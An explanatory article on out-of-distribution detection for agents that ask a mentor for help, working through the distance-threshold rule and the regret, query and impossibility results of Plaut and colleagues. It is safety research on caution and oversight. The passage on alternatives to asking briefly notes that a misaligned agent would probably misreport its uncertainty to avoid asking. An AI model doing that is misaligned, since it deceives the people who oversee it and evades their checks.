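# Out-of-distribution detection by distance to past experience, for agents that ask for help

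## Unfamiliar states and the distance to past experience

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system learned from. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which can reject an unfamiliar image and wait for the next one. An agent has less freedom because it must act at every step.

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. The *state* is a numerical description of the situation at one step, and the *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2014) used a simulated motorway as a test. Each state consists of four numbers: the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in each of three traffic lanes. The policy chooses whether to stay in lane, move left or move right. The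 *encoding* is the rule that turns a situation into numbers, and it determines which situations count as close. With these four numbers, a foggy morning and a clear afternoon are the same state whenever the car's lane and the distances match.

The *training distribution* is the range of states an agent meets in training, together with how often it meets each. *Distribution shift* is any difference between that distribution and what the agent meets in use. A state unlike those the agent trained on, or has had help with, is *out-of-distribution*, or unfamiliar. Plaut's undated research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, collects cases where such shifts did harm or could have. Neural networks that learned to spot pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian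 in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

An agent in such a state should ask rather than make its best guess, because its training data may not show which action is right. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot whose work surface was always clear in training but has a vase on it in use. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three, so analysing them better would not settle the matter. The robot could find out by breaking the vase and observing the reaction, but the vase would then be lost. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make the general point that an agent that learns only by trying actions cannot tell in advance whether an untried one will turn out very well or disastrously, so trial and error works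 only where every mistake is recoverable. A *mentor*, a person or system that shows the agent what to do on request, supplies the missing information without the damage. Each request is a *query*.

Agents that learn by copying people have a further reason to ask for help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) write in *ThriftyDAgger* that a robot has no reference behaviour to imitate in states its human demonstrators did not visit. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) likewise attributes the poor performance of policies learned from recorded human trajectories to out-of-distribution states.

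There are alternatives to asking, but none looks sufficient alone. Broader training helps, but situations keep arising that did not exist at training time. Constant human supervision requires a person for every machine and catches errors only if that person reacts before the action takes effect. Asking also has drawbacks. Plaut grants that it may become unworkable at some ratio of agents to supervisors, and that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking. Plaut therefore treats asking as part of training an agent to be aligned, not as a way of detecting a misaligned one. Chernova and Veloso's simulator pauses while the teacher decides, but traffic on a real motorway would keep moving, so an agent outside the laboratory also needs something safe to do until the answer arrives.

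### The ask-or-act rule

The simplest way to decide when to ask needs a memory and a ruler. The agent stores the states it already knows. At each step it computes the *nearest-neighbour distance*, the distance from the present state $s$ to the closest stored state:

$$d(s) = \min_i \lVert s - s_i \rVert$$

If $d(s)$ exceeds a threshold, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts. The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

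Suppose an agent has stored the states (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2), and asks for help when the nearest one is farther away than a threshold of 0.5. It arrives at (0.3, 0.1). The distance to (0,0) is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.32$, and the other two stored states are 0.71 and 1.92 away. The smallest distance is below the threshold, so the agent acts. Later it arrives at (4,3). The nearest stored state is (0,2), at a distance of $\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2} \approx 4.12$, so the agent asks. The mentor demonstrates an action, and the agent stores it with the state (4,3). If the agent later reaches (4.2, 3.1), it will be 0.22 from a stored state and will not need to ask. Queries can become rarer over time because each one covers a small neighbourhood of states.

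Such coverage is useful only if the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a nearby state. This assumption is called *local generalization*. Formally, the loss from using the mentor's action from another state grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two states, so keeping that distance below the threshold limits the loss.

The rule has several versions. Chernova and Veloso set the threshold to three times the average nearest-neighbour distance within the stored data, rather than picking it by hand. For the three states above, those distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the threshold would be 4. The agent would still ask at (4,3), which is just over the threshold, but it would act at (3,3), more than three units from any state it had seen. The formula is very permissive here because the points are few and scattered. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State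 and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same distance test, but in an unknown state their agent switches to a baseline controller instead of asking for help. This controller, assumed to be safe but not very good, steers the agent back to known states.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. In a refinement of the plain rule, the agent first works out which action it would take, then measures the distance only to stored states where the mentor took that action. Suppose the mentor went left at (0,0) and right at the other two states. If an agent at (0.3, 0.1) proposes to go right, it ignores (0,0), even though that state is the closest. The nearest state where the mentor went right is (1,0), at a distance of 0.71,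 so the agent asks for help where the plain rule would have let it act.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

An *exact distance oracle*, an idealised device that returns the true nearest-neighbour distance, would never misclassify a state, as long as "unfamiliar" means only "farther away than the threshold". A *detector* is a real method that scores each state's unfamiliarity and compares the score with a threshold. It can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is an unfamiliar state treated as familiar, so the agent acts when it should have asked for help. A *false alarm* is a familiar state treated as unfamiliar, which takes up the mentor's time.

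Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms on familiar states but misses more unfamiliar ones, and lowering it does the opposite. For example, a detector might give four familiar states the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and four unfamiliar states the scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.45 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

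No threshold eliminates both missed unfamiliar states and false alarms, because the scores overlap, with one unfamiliar state scoring 0.3 and one familiar state scoring 0.6. Avoiding both errors would require a score that better separates familiar from unfamiliar states.

Researchers therefore like measures that do not depend on a hand-picked threshold. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. The imaginary detector orders 13 of the 16 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 81%; guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%. *FPR95*, for which lower is better, is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. With only four familiar states, accepting 95% means accepting all four, which requires a threshold of at least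 0.6. At 0.6, the detector also accepts two of the four unfamiliar states, so its FPR95 is 50%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which is confusing here because "positive" means "accepted as familiar", so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector missed.

An agent's designer would want to know how many needless queries the agent will make and how much harm its misses will do, and neither number measures these. Suppose an agent runs for 10,000 steps and meets ten unfamiliar states. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar states produces about 500 needless queries, and at an FPR95 of 50% the agent still acts in about five of the ten states where it should have asked. Those five misses might be trivial or fatal.

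In practice, the threshold often depends on how much help the mentor is willing to give. Hoque and colleagues let the supervisor set a budget, the share of time steps on which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 10%, the threshold for unfamiliarity is the score that 90% of previously visited states fall below. This avoids much of the tuning and roughly controls how often the robot asks, but it doesn't control the rate of misses.

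A badly placed threshold can make an agent both ask for help needlessly and act when it should ask. Chernova and Veloso illustrate this with thresholds on a classifier's confidence. In one drawing, the classifier separates two actions perfectly, yet the threshold marks 28% of the points as uncertain. In another, the threshold is so lax that the agent acts in a region where the right action is unclear. With the best single threshold they found by hand, the agent in their driving task requested help until it had 1,008 demonstrations and still spent 3.8% of its time in contact with other cars. Calculating separate thresholds from the data for different parts of the policy halved both figures, to 504 demonstrations and 1.9%. This was one simulated task, but the improvement did not require a different kind of model.

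### Unfamiliar, uncertain and dangerous

A state's unfamiliarity, the model's uncertainty about it and its danger often occur together, but any one of them can occur without the other two, so none is a reliable proxy for another.

A state can be unfamiliar even when the model is confident and nothing is at stake. If the coffee robot has trained only with white countertops, a green countertop puts it far from every stored state. The policy may still give nearly all its probability to the usual movement, and that movement is fine. Confidence far from the data is not unusual. Chernova and Veloso point out that if the training points form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle, which is why they measure distance as well as confidence.

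A model can be uncertain in a state that is familiar and harmless. On an empty motorway, for example, the teacher might sometimes have kept to the centre lane and sometimes drifted left for no particular reason. The agent then has hundreds of stored examples of this state, but its policy splits evenly between two actions, both acceptable. Chernova and Veloso call states "ambiguous" when demonstrations of different actions overlap. More demonstrations may resolve the ambiguity, but not if the teacher is inconsistent.

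A state can be dangerous without being new or puzzling. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. The robot may have done this many times, and its policy may predict the next movement with high confidence, but there is very little room for error. They therefore argue that novelty alone is the wrong trigger, and their robot asks for help when a state is novel or when a separately learned estimate of its chance of completing the task is low.

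There is a decent argument that unfamiliarity and danger tend to coincide, so the distinction may matter less in practice. *HG-DAgger* (2018), which describes a training method where a human expert takes over whenever they see fit, observes that experts avoid risky regions when they can, so the regions with few examples are also likely to be riskier. García and Fernández define risk by distance, giving a state risk 0 if it lies within the threshold of a stored case and risk 1 otherwise. They assume that the stored cases come from a safe controller and that every state where damage occurs lies in unknown territory. That may be close enough to the truth for a helicopter hovering in open air, but it fails for the utensil, because the familiar path passes within a centimetre of harm.

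The plain distance rule partly accounts for danger, since local generalization assumes a limit on how fast the loss can grow with distance. The loss grows quickly near the mouth, so a single threshold for the whole state space would have to be tight enough for that spot. The robot would then ask for help constantly while its arm moves through empty air.

Uncertainty and unfamiliarity are harder to keep apart, because engineers often use one to measure the other. Hoque and colleagues compute their "novelty" score by training several copies of the policy on different resamplings of the demonstrations and measuring how much the copies disagree about the action. The score uses model uncertainty, rather than a distance, as a substitute for unfamiliarity. Plaut defends this kind of substitution where nothing better is available, since most developers of language models do not release the training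 data and outsiders therefore cannot measure a distance to it. The donut problem can still occur if all the copies are confident in the same empty middle.

### What the proofs ask for

The proofs require the agent to have an exact distance oracle, though not the encoding itself. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues presented this as a light demand because the nearest-neighbour distance is the only nontrivial operation their algorithm performs on its inputs, and it could be modelled as the score of an OOD detector, of which many exist. They are more guarded in the 2025 paper, where they list the algorithm's reliance on "perfectly computing distances between states" as a limitation and compare it to requiring a perfect OOD detector, which they describe as a major open problem. The research agenda calls the requirement "unrealistic". Plaut also leaves open whether standard detectors compute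 anything like a distance in a suitable encoding.

In the worked example, if a detector gives (4,3) a score of 0.3 when the true distance is 4.12, the agent acts without the limit on harm that a true distance below 0.5 would guarantee.

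## What has been proved for an agent that measures distance exactly

In their 2024 paper on mentors, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Plaut and colleagues give the agent the single goal of avoiding disaster about as well as its mentor would. Their 2025 paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, builds on this by adding rewards and actions with permanent effects. Both guarantees assume an exact distance oracle, which may not be possible to build.

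### An agent that never sees its payoffs

A run lasts $T$ steps. At each step $t$ the agent sees a state $s_t$, described by $n$ numbers, and picks one of finitely many actions, with or without a query. The payoff $\mu_t(s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. A *catastrophe* is any irreparable error, such as a serious medical mistake or a disaster for society.

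The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs at each step. If every payoff is 0.999, that chance is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000, so a low average risk per step is not enough to make a long run safe.

The agent never observes these payoffs, just as people find out whether a car crashed but not how likely the crash was. The agent therefore learns only from queries, each of which reveals the mentor's action $\pi^m(s_t)$ in the current state. Since the payoffs cannot influence what the agent does, a guarantee about its behaviour holds for every payoff function that fits the assumptions.

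Regret in the 2024 paper is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues use the logarithms of these products and a version with sums, which they interpret as the total irreversible damage. The mentor need not be perfect, but a guarantee relative to a reckless mentor is worth little. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the system at all if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

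Standard theory of online learning, where an agent learns while it acts, requires only that total regret grow more slowly than $T$. An agent that made 1,000 fatal errors in a million steps could meet that requirement. Here the *total* regret must shrink to zero as $T$ grows. Harm only accumulates within a run, but total regret can be smaller in runs that are planned to be longer, because an agent that expects to run for longer uses a stricter threshold from the start. The number of queries must also grow more slowly than $T$, so that the share of steps with a query falls towards zero.

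### Local generalization

Written as a formula, local generalization requires a constant $L$ such that for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\bigl|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

Both payoffs on the left are for acting in the present state $s$. The first is for the mentor's action in $s$, and the second is for the action the mentor took in $s'$. If $L$ is 0.1 and the states are 0.3 apart, using the action from $s'$ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.03. The agent does not need to know $L$.

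Whether the inequality holds depends on the encoding. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on two X-rays, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only the size would place two very different cases close together. A better encoding would place them far apart. The assumption requires only that some suitable encoding exists, which makes it easier to satisfy in principle, but the difficulty shifts to the oracle, which has to measure distances in that encoding.

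The assumption is necessary. Suppose the payoff is 1 when the agent matches the mentor and 0 otherwise. A single mistake is then fatal, however close the state is to a familiar one. Plaut and colleagues show that no agent that makes few queries can reliably avoid every mistake, even under the learnability conditions that their positive results rely on.

### Why a mentor and a distance are not enough

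Plaut and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. If an agent's number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, its expected regret tends to 1 in the worst case, which means the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the states are drawn independently at random from the interval between 0 and 1, and even when the agent knows $L$ and all the future states in advance.

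The proof divides the interval into equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section, while the other action's payoff is 1 at the edges and falls in a straight line towards the middle, as steeply as $L$ allows. Because both actions have a payoff of 1 at every edge, the coin flips can be independent without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other, and the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked.

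In the proof, the number of sections is roughly the geometric mean of the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent might be able to ask in all of them. If there were as many sections as steps, each section would be so narrow that a wrong action could lower the chance of surviving a step by at most $L/(2T)$. Even an agent that was wrong at every step would then survive with a probability of about $e^{-L/2}$ or better, which is 61% for $L = 1$.

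For example, with $L = 1$, a million steps and 10,000 queries, there are 100,000 sections, and at least 90,000 of them never contain a query. The agent guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000, and each wrong guess has an average chance of 2.5 in a million of being fatal. The agent's chance of surviving is roughly $e^{-1.125}$, or 32%. For a billion steps and a million queries, the same calculation gives about 2%, whereas the mentor would be certain to survive both runs.

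Plaut and colleagues write in the published abstract that the agent either queries the mentor at a linear rate, so that the mentor's workload grows in proportion to the length of the run, or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe.

### What a learnable policy class adds

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern. If the agent instead knew that the mentor goes left below some cut-off and right above it, then after seeing the mentor go left at 0.30 and right at 0.32, it would be unsure only about the states in between. It could predict the mentor's action in thousands of sections where it never asked.

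A *policy class* is the set of policies that the mentor might be following. The positive results require the agent to know this set, the mentor's policy to belong to it, and the set to be learnable in one of two senses.

The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of states on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of two actions. The cut-off class has dimension 1, because none of its policies goes right at 0.3 and left at 0.6. In the impossibility proof the dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if the environment cannot put too much probability on a small region of states. Formally, the environment must be *$\sigma$-smooth*, meaning that no region is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a uniform baseline,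 a region that fills 1% of the space can have at most 10% of the probability.

The proofs require a finite *Littlestone dimension* when the environment can pick each state at will. This dimension is the number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence of states can force on the best possible learner. The condition is much stronger than a finite VC dimension, and even the cut-off class fails it, because the environment can always choose another state in the gap where the cut-off could still lie. The 2024 paper leaves open whether a finite VC dimension would be enough in this setting, although Plaut and colleagues show that it is for some classes.

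These are the usual conditions for learning when mistakes are harmless. The positive results therefore show that if the agent could learn to predict the mentor where nothing is at stake, it can also learn safely where mistakes are irreparable, provided it can ask for help. This is an achievement, but Plaut and colleagues list knowledge of the policy class among their limiting assumptions, and nobody can write down the policy class of a surgeon.

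### The algorithm, line by line

The agent in the 2025 paper has a *default learner*, which predicts the mentor's action, and a distance test, which determines whether the agent may act on the prediction. In one version, the default learner starts with a finite list of equally weighted candidate policies and makes its prediction by a weighted random vote among them. Whenever it sees an answer from the mentor, it multiplies the weight of each candidate that was wrong by $1/e$, or about 0.37, and rescales the weights.

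Algorithm 2 of the paper runs as follows.

1. The agent starts with an empty memory $X$, a threshold $\varepsilon$ and a known number of steps $T$.
2. At each step it observes the state $s_t$.
3. It assembles a separate record for the default learner. The record contains the past states, the default learner's own past proposals, and the mentor's answers from those steps where the default learner chose to ask.
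4. The default learner decides at random whether to ask, with probability $k/T$, so that it makes about $k$ queries over the run. It also proposes an action $\tilde a_t$, without seeing the mentor's answer for this step.
5. The agent computes the distance from $s_t$ to the nearest state in $X$ **where the mentor took the action $\tilde a_t$**. If there is no such state, the distance counts as infinite.
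6. If the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the state and that action to $X$.
7. Otherwise the agent takes $\tilde a_t$. If the default learner chose to ask at this step, the agent queries the mentor too, but only to train the default learner.

In the last line, when a random query falls on a familiar state, the agent learns what the mentor would do but still takes its own proposed action. An engineer would presumably let it use the mentor's answer, but the proof doesn't need this because the distance test has already limited the possible harm.

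The agent keeps the separate record in line 3 because the default learner's guarantee assumes that it receives answers at random times. Queries about unfamiliar states are not random, so the agent withholds their answers from the default learner unless a random query fell on the same step.

Line 5, which refines the plain ask-or-act rule, matters most for replacing the oracle. If the mentor went left in a nearby state, the agent has evidence that going left is nearly as good as the mentor's choice in the current state, but no evidence about going right.

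An ordinary OOD detector gives a state one score, regardless of the agent's proposed action. With such a detector in line 5, the agent would act whenever any stored state was close, and the proof does not cover that rule. The direct substitute would be a separate score for each action, calculated only from states where the mentor took that action. The algorithm only checks whether the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, so any score that always increases with the distance would work in place of the exact distance, as long as the designer knew which score corresponds to $\varepsilon$.

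### Mistakes times cost per mistake

A step is a *mistake* if the default learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action, and $R$ is an upper bound on the expected number of mistakes. On every other step, the agent takes the mentor's action whether or not it asks, so it loses nothing.

When the proposal is a mistake and the state is unfamiliar, the agent asks and copies the mentor, so it again loses nothing. The remaining case is a mistaken proposal in a familiar state. Then the memory contains a state $s'$, at most $\varepsilon$ away, where the mentor took the proposed action. So $\tilde a_t = \pi^m(s')$, and local generalization gives

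$$\mu_t(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - \mu_t(s_t,\tilde a_t) \;\le\; L\,\lVert s_t - s'\rVert \;\le\; L\varepsilon$$

With at most $R$ expected mistakes that cost at most $L\varepsilon$ each,

$$\text{total regret} \;\le\; R \cdot L\varepsilon$$

This is the version with sums. For the version with logarithms of products, Plaut and colleagues divide the right-hand side by the lowest possible payoff, which must then be above zero.

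The agent needs both parts to do this. Without the distance test, the default learner would make few mistakes, but each could be fatal. Without the default learner, the agent could copy the mentor's action from the nearest stored state. It could then lose up to $L\varepsilon$ on every step, for a total of $TL\varepsilon$. That total vanishes only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/T$, and covering even a one-dimensional interval at that spacing takes more than $T$ queries. This is another way to see the impossibility theorem.

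The size of $R$ depends on how often the default learner asks. A learner that saw the mentor's answer at every step would make on the order of $d\log T + 1/\sigma$ mistakes, where $d$ is the VC dimension. If it sees only $k$ answers at random times, its error rate on the steps it sees is also its error rate on the steps it does not see. The limit on mistakes becomes roughly

$$R \approx \frac{T}{k}\left(d\log k + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

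Plaut and colleagues then choose

$$k = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}, \qquad \varepsilon = T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}$$

Leaving out constants and logarithms, $R$ grows like $T^{1/(2n+2)}$, but $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $T^{-2/(2n+2)}$. Their product shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so total regret tends to zero even though the number of mistakes keeps growing. A million steps with $n = 1$ would give about 32 mistakes and a threshold of 0.001, for a total regret of about $0.03L$.

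### How many queries this takes

The agent makes about $k$ random queries to train the default learner. It also asks for help in unfamiliar states, and a packing argument bounds the number of those queries.

If the default learner correctly proposed the mentor's action in two unfamiliar states, and the action was the same in both, the states must be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise the first would have made the second familiar. An $n$-dimensional region of diameter $D$ has room for only about $(D/\varepsilon)^n$ points with that spacing. At a spacing of 0.1, about ten points fit on a line of length 1, a hundred in a unit square, and ten billion in a ten-dimensional unit cube.

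The argument fails for unfamiliar states where the proposal was wrong. Suppose the agent proposes to go right at (4,3) and the mentor goes left. The memory now contains (4,3) as a state for going left. If the agent arrives at (4.1, 3) and again proposes to go right, the stored state does not count and it has to ask again. Such repeats can happen at nearly the same place until the default learner improves, but each is a mistake, so there are at most $R$ of them on average. Adding up, with $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of actions, the number of queries is at most on the order of

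$$k + R + |\mathcal A|\,\frac{\mathbb E[D^n]}{\varepsilon^n}$$

With the chosen values of $k$ and $\varepsilon$, the largest power of $T$ in this sum is $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The share of steps with a query therefore falls like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which is very slow when $n$ is large. The table shows the shares for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms and taking $D = 1$.

| Numbers per state ($n$) | Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Queries about unfamiliar states, $\varepsilon^{-n}$ | Overall query rate, from $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
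|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% of steps | 3% of steps |
| 10 | 0.28 | 28% of steps | 53% of steps |
| 100 | 0.87 | 87% of steps | 93% of steps |

An agent that described its situation with 100 numbers could therefore ask for help almost constantly for a million steps without breaking the bound. With ten numbers, the bound on the rate would fall to 10% only in a run of $10^{22}$ steps, which would take about 300 billion years at a thousand steps per second. The bound would be more useful for Chernova and Veloso's motorway task, which uses four numbers, because it would limit the rate to about 25% over a million steps. It would not be useful for a camera image.

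The query rate for $n = 1$ comes almost entirely from training the default learner, rather than from unfamiliar states. In higher dimensions, both kinds of query become common. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear for large $n$. They expect that an initial set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. The figures are also worst-case limits, so an agent whose states stay near a few often-visited paths would need far fewer queries than the formula gives.

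The limit on queries about unfamiliar states also depends on the range of states the agent visits. If the agent covers a region twice as wide, the limit rises by a factor of $2^n$. The algorithm does not need to know this range in advance, but an agent that kept moving into new regions might never become self-sufficient.

The 2024 algorithm's query limit grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, which for $n = 1$ is 10% of a million steps instead of 3%. But its regret shrinks somewhat faster, like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$.

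### Actions with permanent effects

So far the comparison with the mentor has used the states that the agent happened to reach, so it can hide a disastrous choice. For example, the agent's first action might lead either to a state with high reward forever or to a state with no reward and no exit. Plaut and colleagues call these states Heaven and Hell. Once the agent is in Hell, no action earns any reward, so the agent does as well there as any mentor could.

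The 2025 paper closes this loophole by using a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Some states may be unreachable from others, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now measured by comparing two separate runs of $T$ steps from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is $T - 1$.

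The algorithm needs no changes for this setting. The proof splits the agent's regret into two parts by asking what the mentor would have earned in the agent's states:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_t \bigl[r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)) - r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\bigr]}_{\text{worse states}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_t \bigl[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t,a_t)\bigr]}_{\text{worse actions}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, between 0 and 1, and $s^m_t$ is the state the mentor would be in at step $t$.

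To limit the loss from worse states, the proof defines the payoff as the probability that the next state falls in a chosen set of states. If the transition probabilities satisfy local generalization, so does this payoff, and the earlier guarantee applies to it. A different set can be chosen for each step, after the fact, because payoffs never influence the agent's behaviour. Therefore, at every step, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states is at most $\rho$ below the mentor's, where $\rho$ is the earlier total regret.

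The loss from worse states is then at most $\rho$ per step, or $T\rho$ over the run. The loss from worse actions is at most $\rho$ in total if the rewards also satisfy local generalization, though a variant of the proof does without that condition. Together,

$$\text{regret in the decision process} \;\le\; (T+1)\,\rho$$

Since $\rho$ shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, the right-hand side grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and the average loss per step goes to zero. The bound would be useless if $\rho$ stayed constant, so the total chance of catastrophe must go to zero, not just its average.

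Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states. They know of two earlier regret guarantees with outside help in irreversible environments, both from 2019, but those assume finitely many states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one. However, the bound on average loss converges as slowly as the query rate. For $n = 10$ and a million steps, the bound is about $0.53L$ per step, while the reward never exceeds 1.

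### What an error in the distance does

Neither paper analyses an inexact distance. Theorem 5 in the 2025 paper contains the regret and query bounds above, and its proof is easy to repeat with a measured distance $\hat d$ in place of the true distance $d$. The working here repeats the proof in this way, and Plaut and colleagues do not state the result.

The limit $R$ on the number of mistakes does not change, because it comes from the default learner, which never uses the distance. The loss from a mistake can change, because the agent now acts whenever $\hat d \le \varepsilon$, so the loss depends on the largest true distance that could produce such a reading. The packing argument can also change, because the agent asks about unfamiliarity whenever $\hat d > \varepsilon$, so the argument depends on the smallest true distance that could produce that reading.

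If the measurement can be wrong by a factor of up to $c$ in either direction, the agent may act at a true distance of $c\varepsilon$ and may ask at a true distance just above $\varepsilon/c$. If it can be wrong by a fixed amount of up to $\delta$, the corresponding distances are $\varepsilon + \delta$ and $\varepsilon - \delta$. The limits become:

| Error in the distance | Loss per mistake, at most | Limit on queries about unfamiliar states, compared with an exact distance |
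|---|---|---|
| None | $L\varepsilon$ | same |
| Factor of up to $c$ | $cL\varepsilon$ | $c^n$ times as high |
| Amount of up to $\varepsilon/2$ | $1.5L\varepsilon$ | $2^n$ times as high |
| Amount of up to $\delta$, less than $\varepsilon$ | $L(\varepsilon+\delta)$ | $\bigl(\varepsilon/(\varepsilon-\delta)\bigr)^n$ times as high |
| Amount of up to $\delta$, more than $\varepsilon$ | $L(\varepsilon+\delta)$ | no limit |

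If distance measurements are off by at most a constant factor $c$, regret still vanishes and the query rate still goes to zero in the long run, because $c$ and $c^n$ do not depend on $T$. The bounds can still grow a lot. An error of up to a factor of two doubles the regret bound, and in ten dimensions it multiplies the limit on queries about unfamiliar states by 1,024.

A fixed error $\delta$ does more harm. The regret bound becomes $R \cdot L(\varepsilon + \delta)$. As $T$ grows, $\varepsilon$ shrinks but $\delta$ stays constant and $R$ keeps rising, so the bound eventually grows instead of vanishing. With $n = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the error raises the bound from about $0.03L$ to $0.35L$ for $T = 10^6$, and from $0.001L$ to about $10L$ for $T = 10^{12}$.

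The agent can also ask for help too often. Once $\delta$ exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$, even a state already in memory may get a reading above $\varepsilon$. The agent could then ask about the same state repeatedly, and the packing argument would no longer limit the number of queries. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the planned run gets longer, any fixed $\delta$ eventually exceeds it. This takes a longer run in high dimensions, where the threshold is looser. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, the threshold does not fall below $\delta$ until the run exceeds $10^{11}$ steps, though the bounds are weak there anyway.

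An error of at most $\varepsilon/2$ changes the bounds by at most a constant factor, but this limit shrinks as $T$ grows, so a detector with a fixed level of noise will exceed it in a long enough run. For $n = 1$, the limit is 0.0005 in a run of a million steps and 0.0000005 in a run of $10^{12}$ steps.

The direction of the error also matters. If the detector never underestimates distance, the agent acts only where the true distance is below $\varepsilon$, so the original regret bound still holds, but the agent asks for help too often. If the detector never overestimates distance, the original query limit still holds, but the harm per mistake rises. A designer who cares more about safety than about the mentor's time should therefore prefer a detector that tends to overestimate distance.

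These are all upper bounds, so they show where the guarantee weakens but do not prove that an agent with a noisy distance will fail. A mistake at a distance of $\varepsilon + \delta$ may cause a loss of $L(\varepsilon + \delta)$, but in most environments many nearby actions are harmless. The derivation also assumes that the error is bounded, whereas a real detector may be accurate on most states and very wrong on a few.

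### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow to answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can only commit or abstain. When it commits, it follows an existing policy and receives a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. When it abstains, it receives exactly 0. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward if it commits and learns nothing if it abstains.

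Familiarity is simpler here than with a mentor because the only familiar point is the origin, where committing is known to be beneficial. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

Liaw and Plaut first show that some caution is necessary. If inputs can lie so far out that their average distance is infinite, any agent that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms commit on the first step because they begin by trying every action at least once.

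They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a vanishing average loss if inputs can lie arbitrarily far from the origin. Suppose every input in a run of $T$ steps lies at distance $T$ from the origin. In one possible world, committing always earns 1. In another, it earns $1 - LT$ at that distance. Committing is good at the origin in both worlds, and the agent cannot tell them apart without committing. Committing even once loses about $LT$ in the bad world, while never committing misses out on a reward of 1 at each of the $T$ steps in the good world. Either way, the agent's regret in one of the worlds grows in proportion to $T$.

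When inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent can do better. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains outside a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there does harm, after which it abstains in that cube for good. The agent does learn by making mistakes, but only where local smoothness limits how bad they can be. Its expected regret is at most on the order of

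$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\cdot\Pr\bigl[\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T\bigr]$$

where $\sigma^2$ now describes the noise in the rewards. The second term is the reward that the agent may forgo by abstaining on distant inputs.

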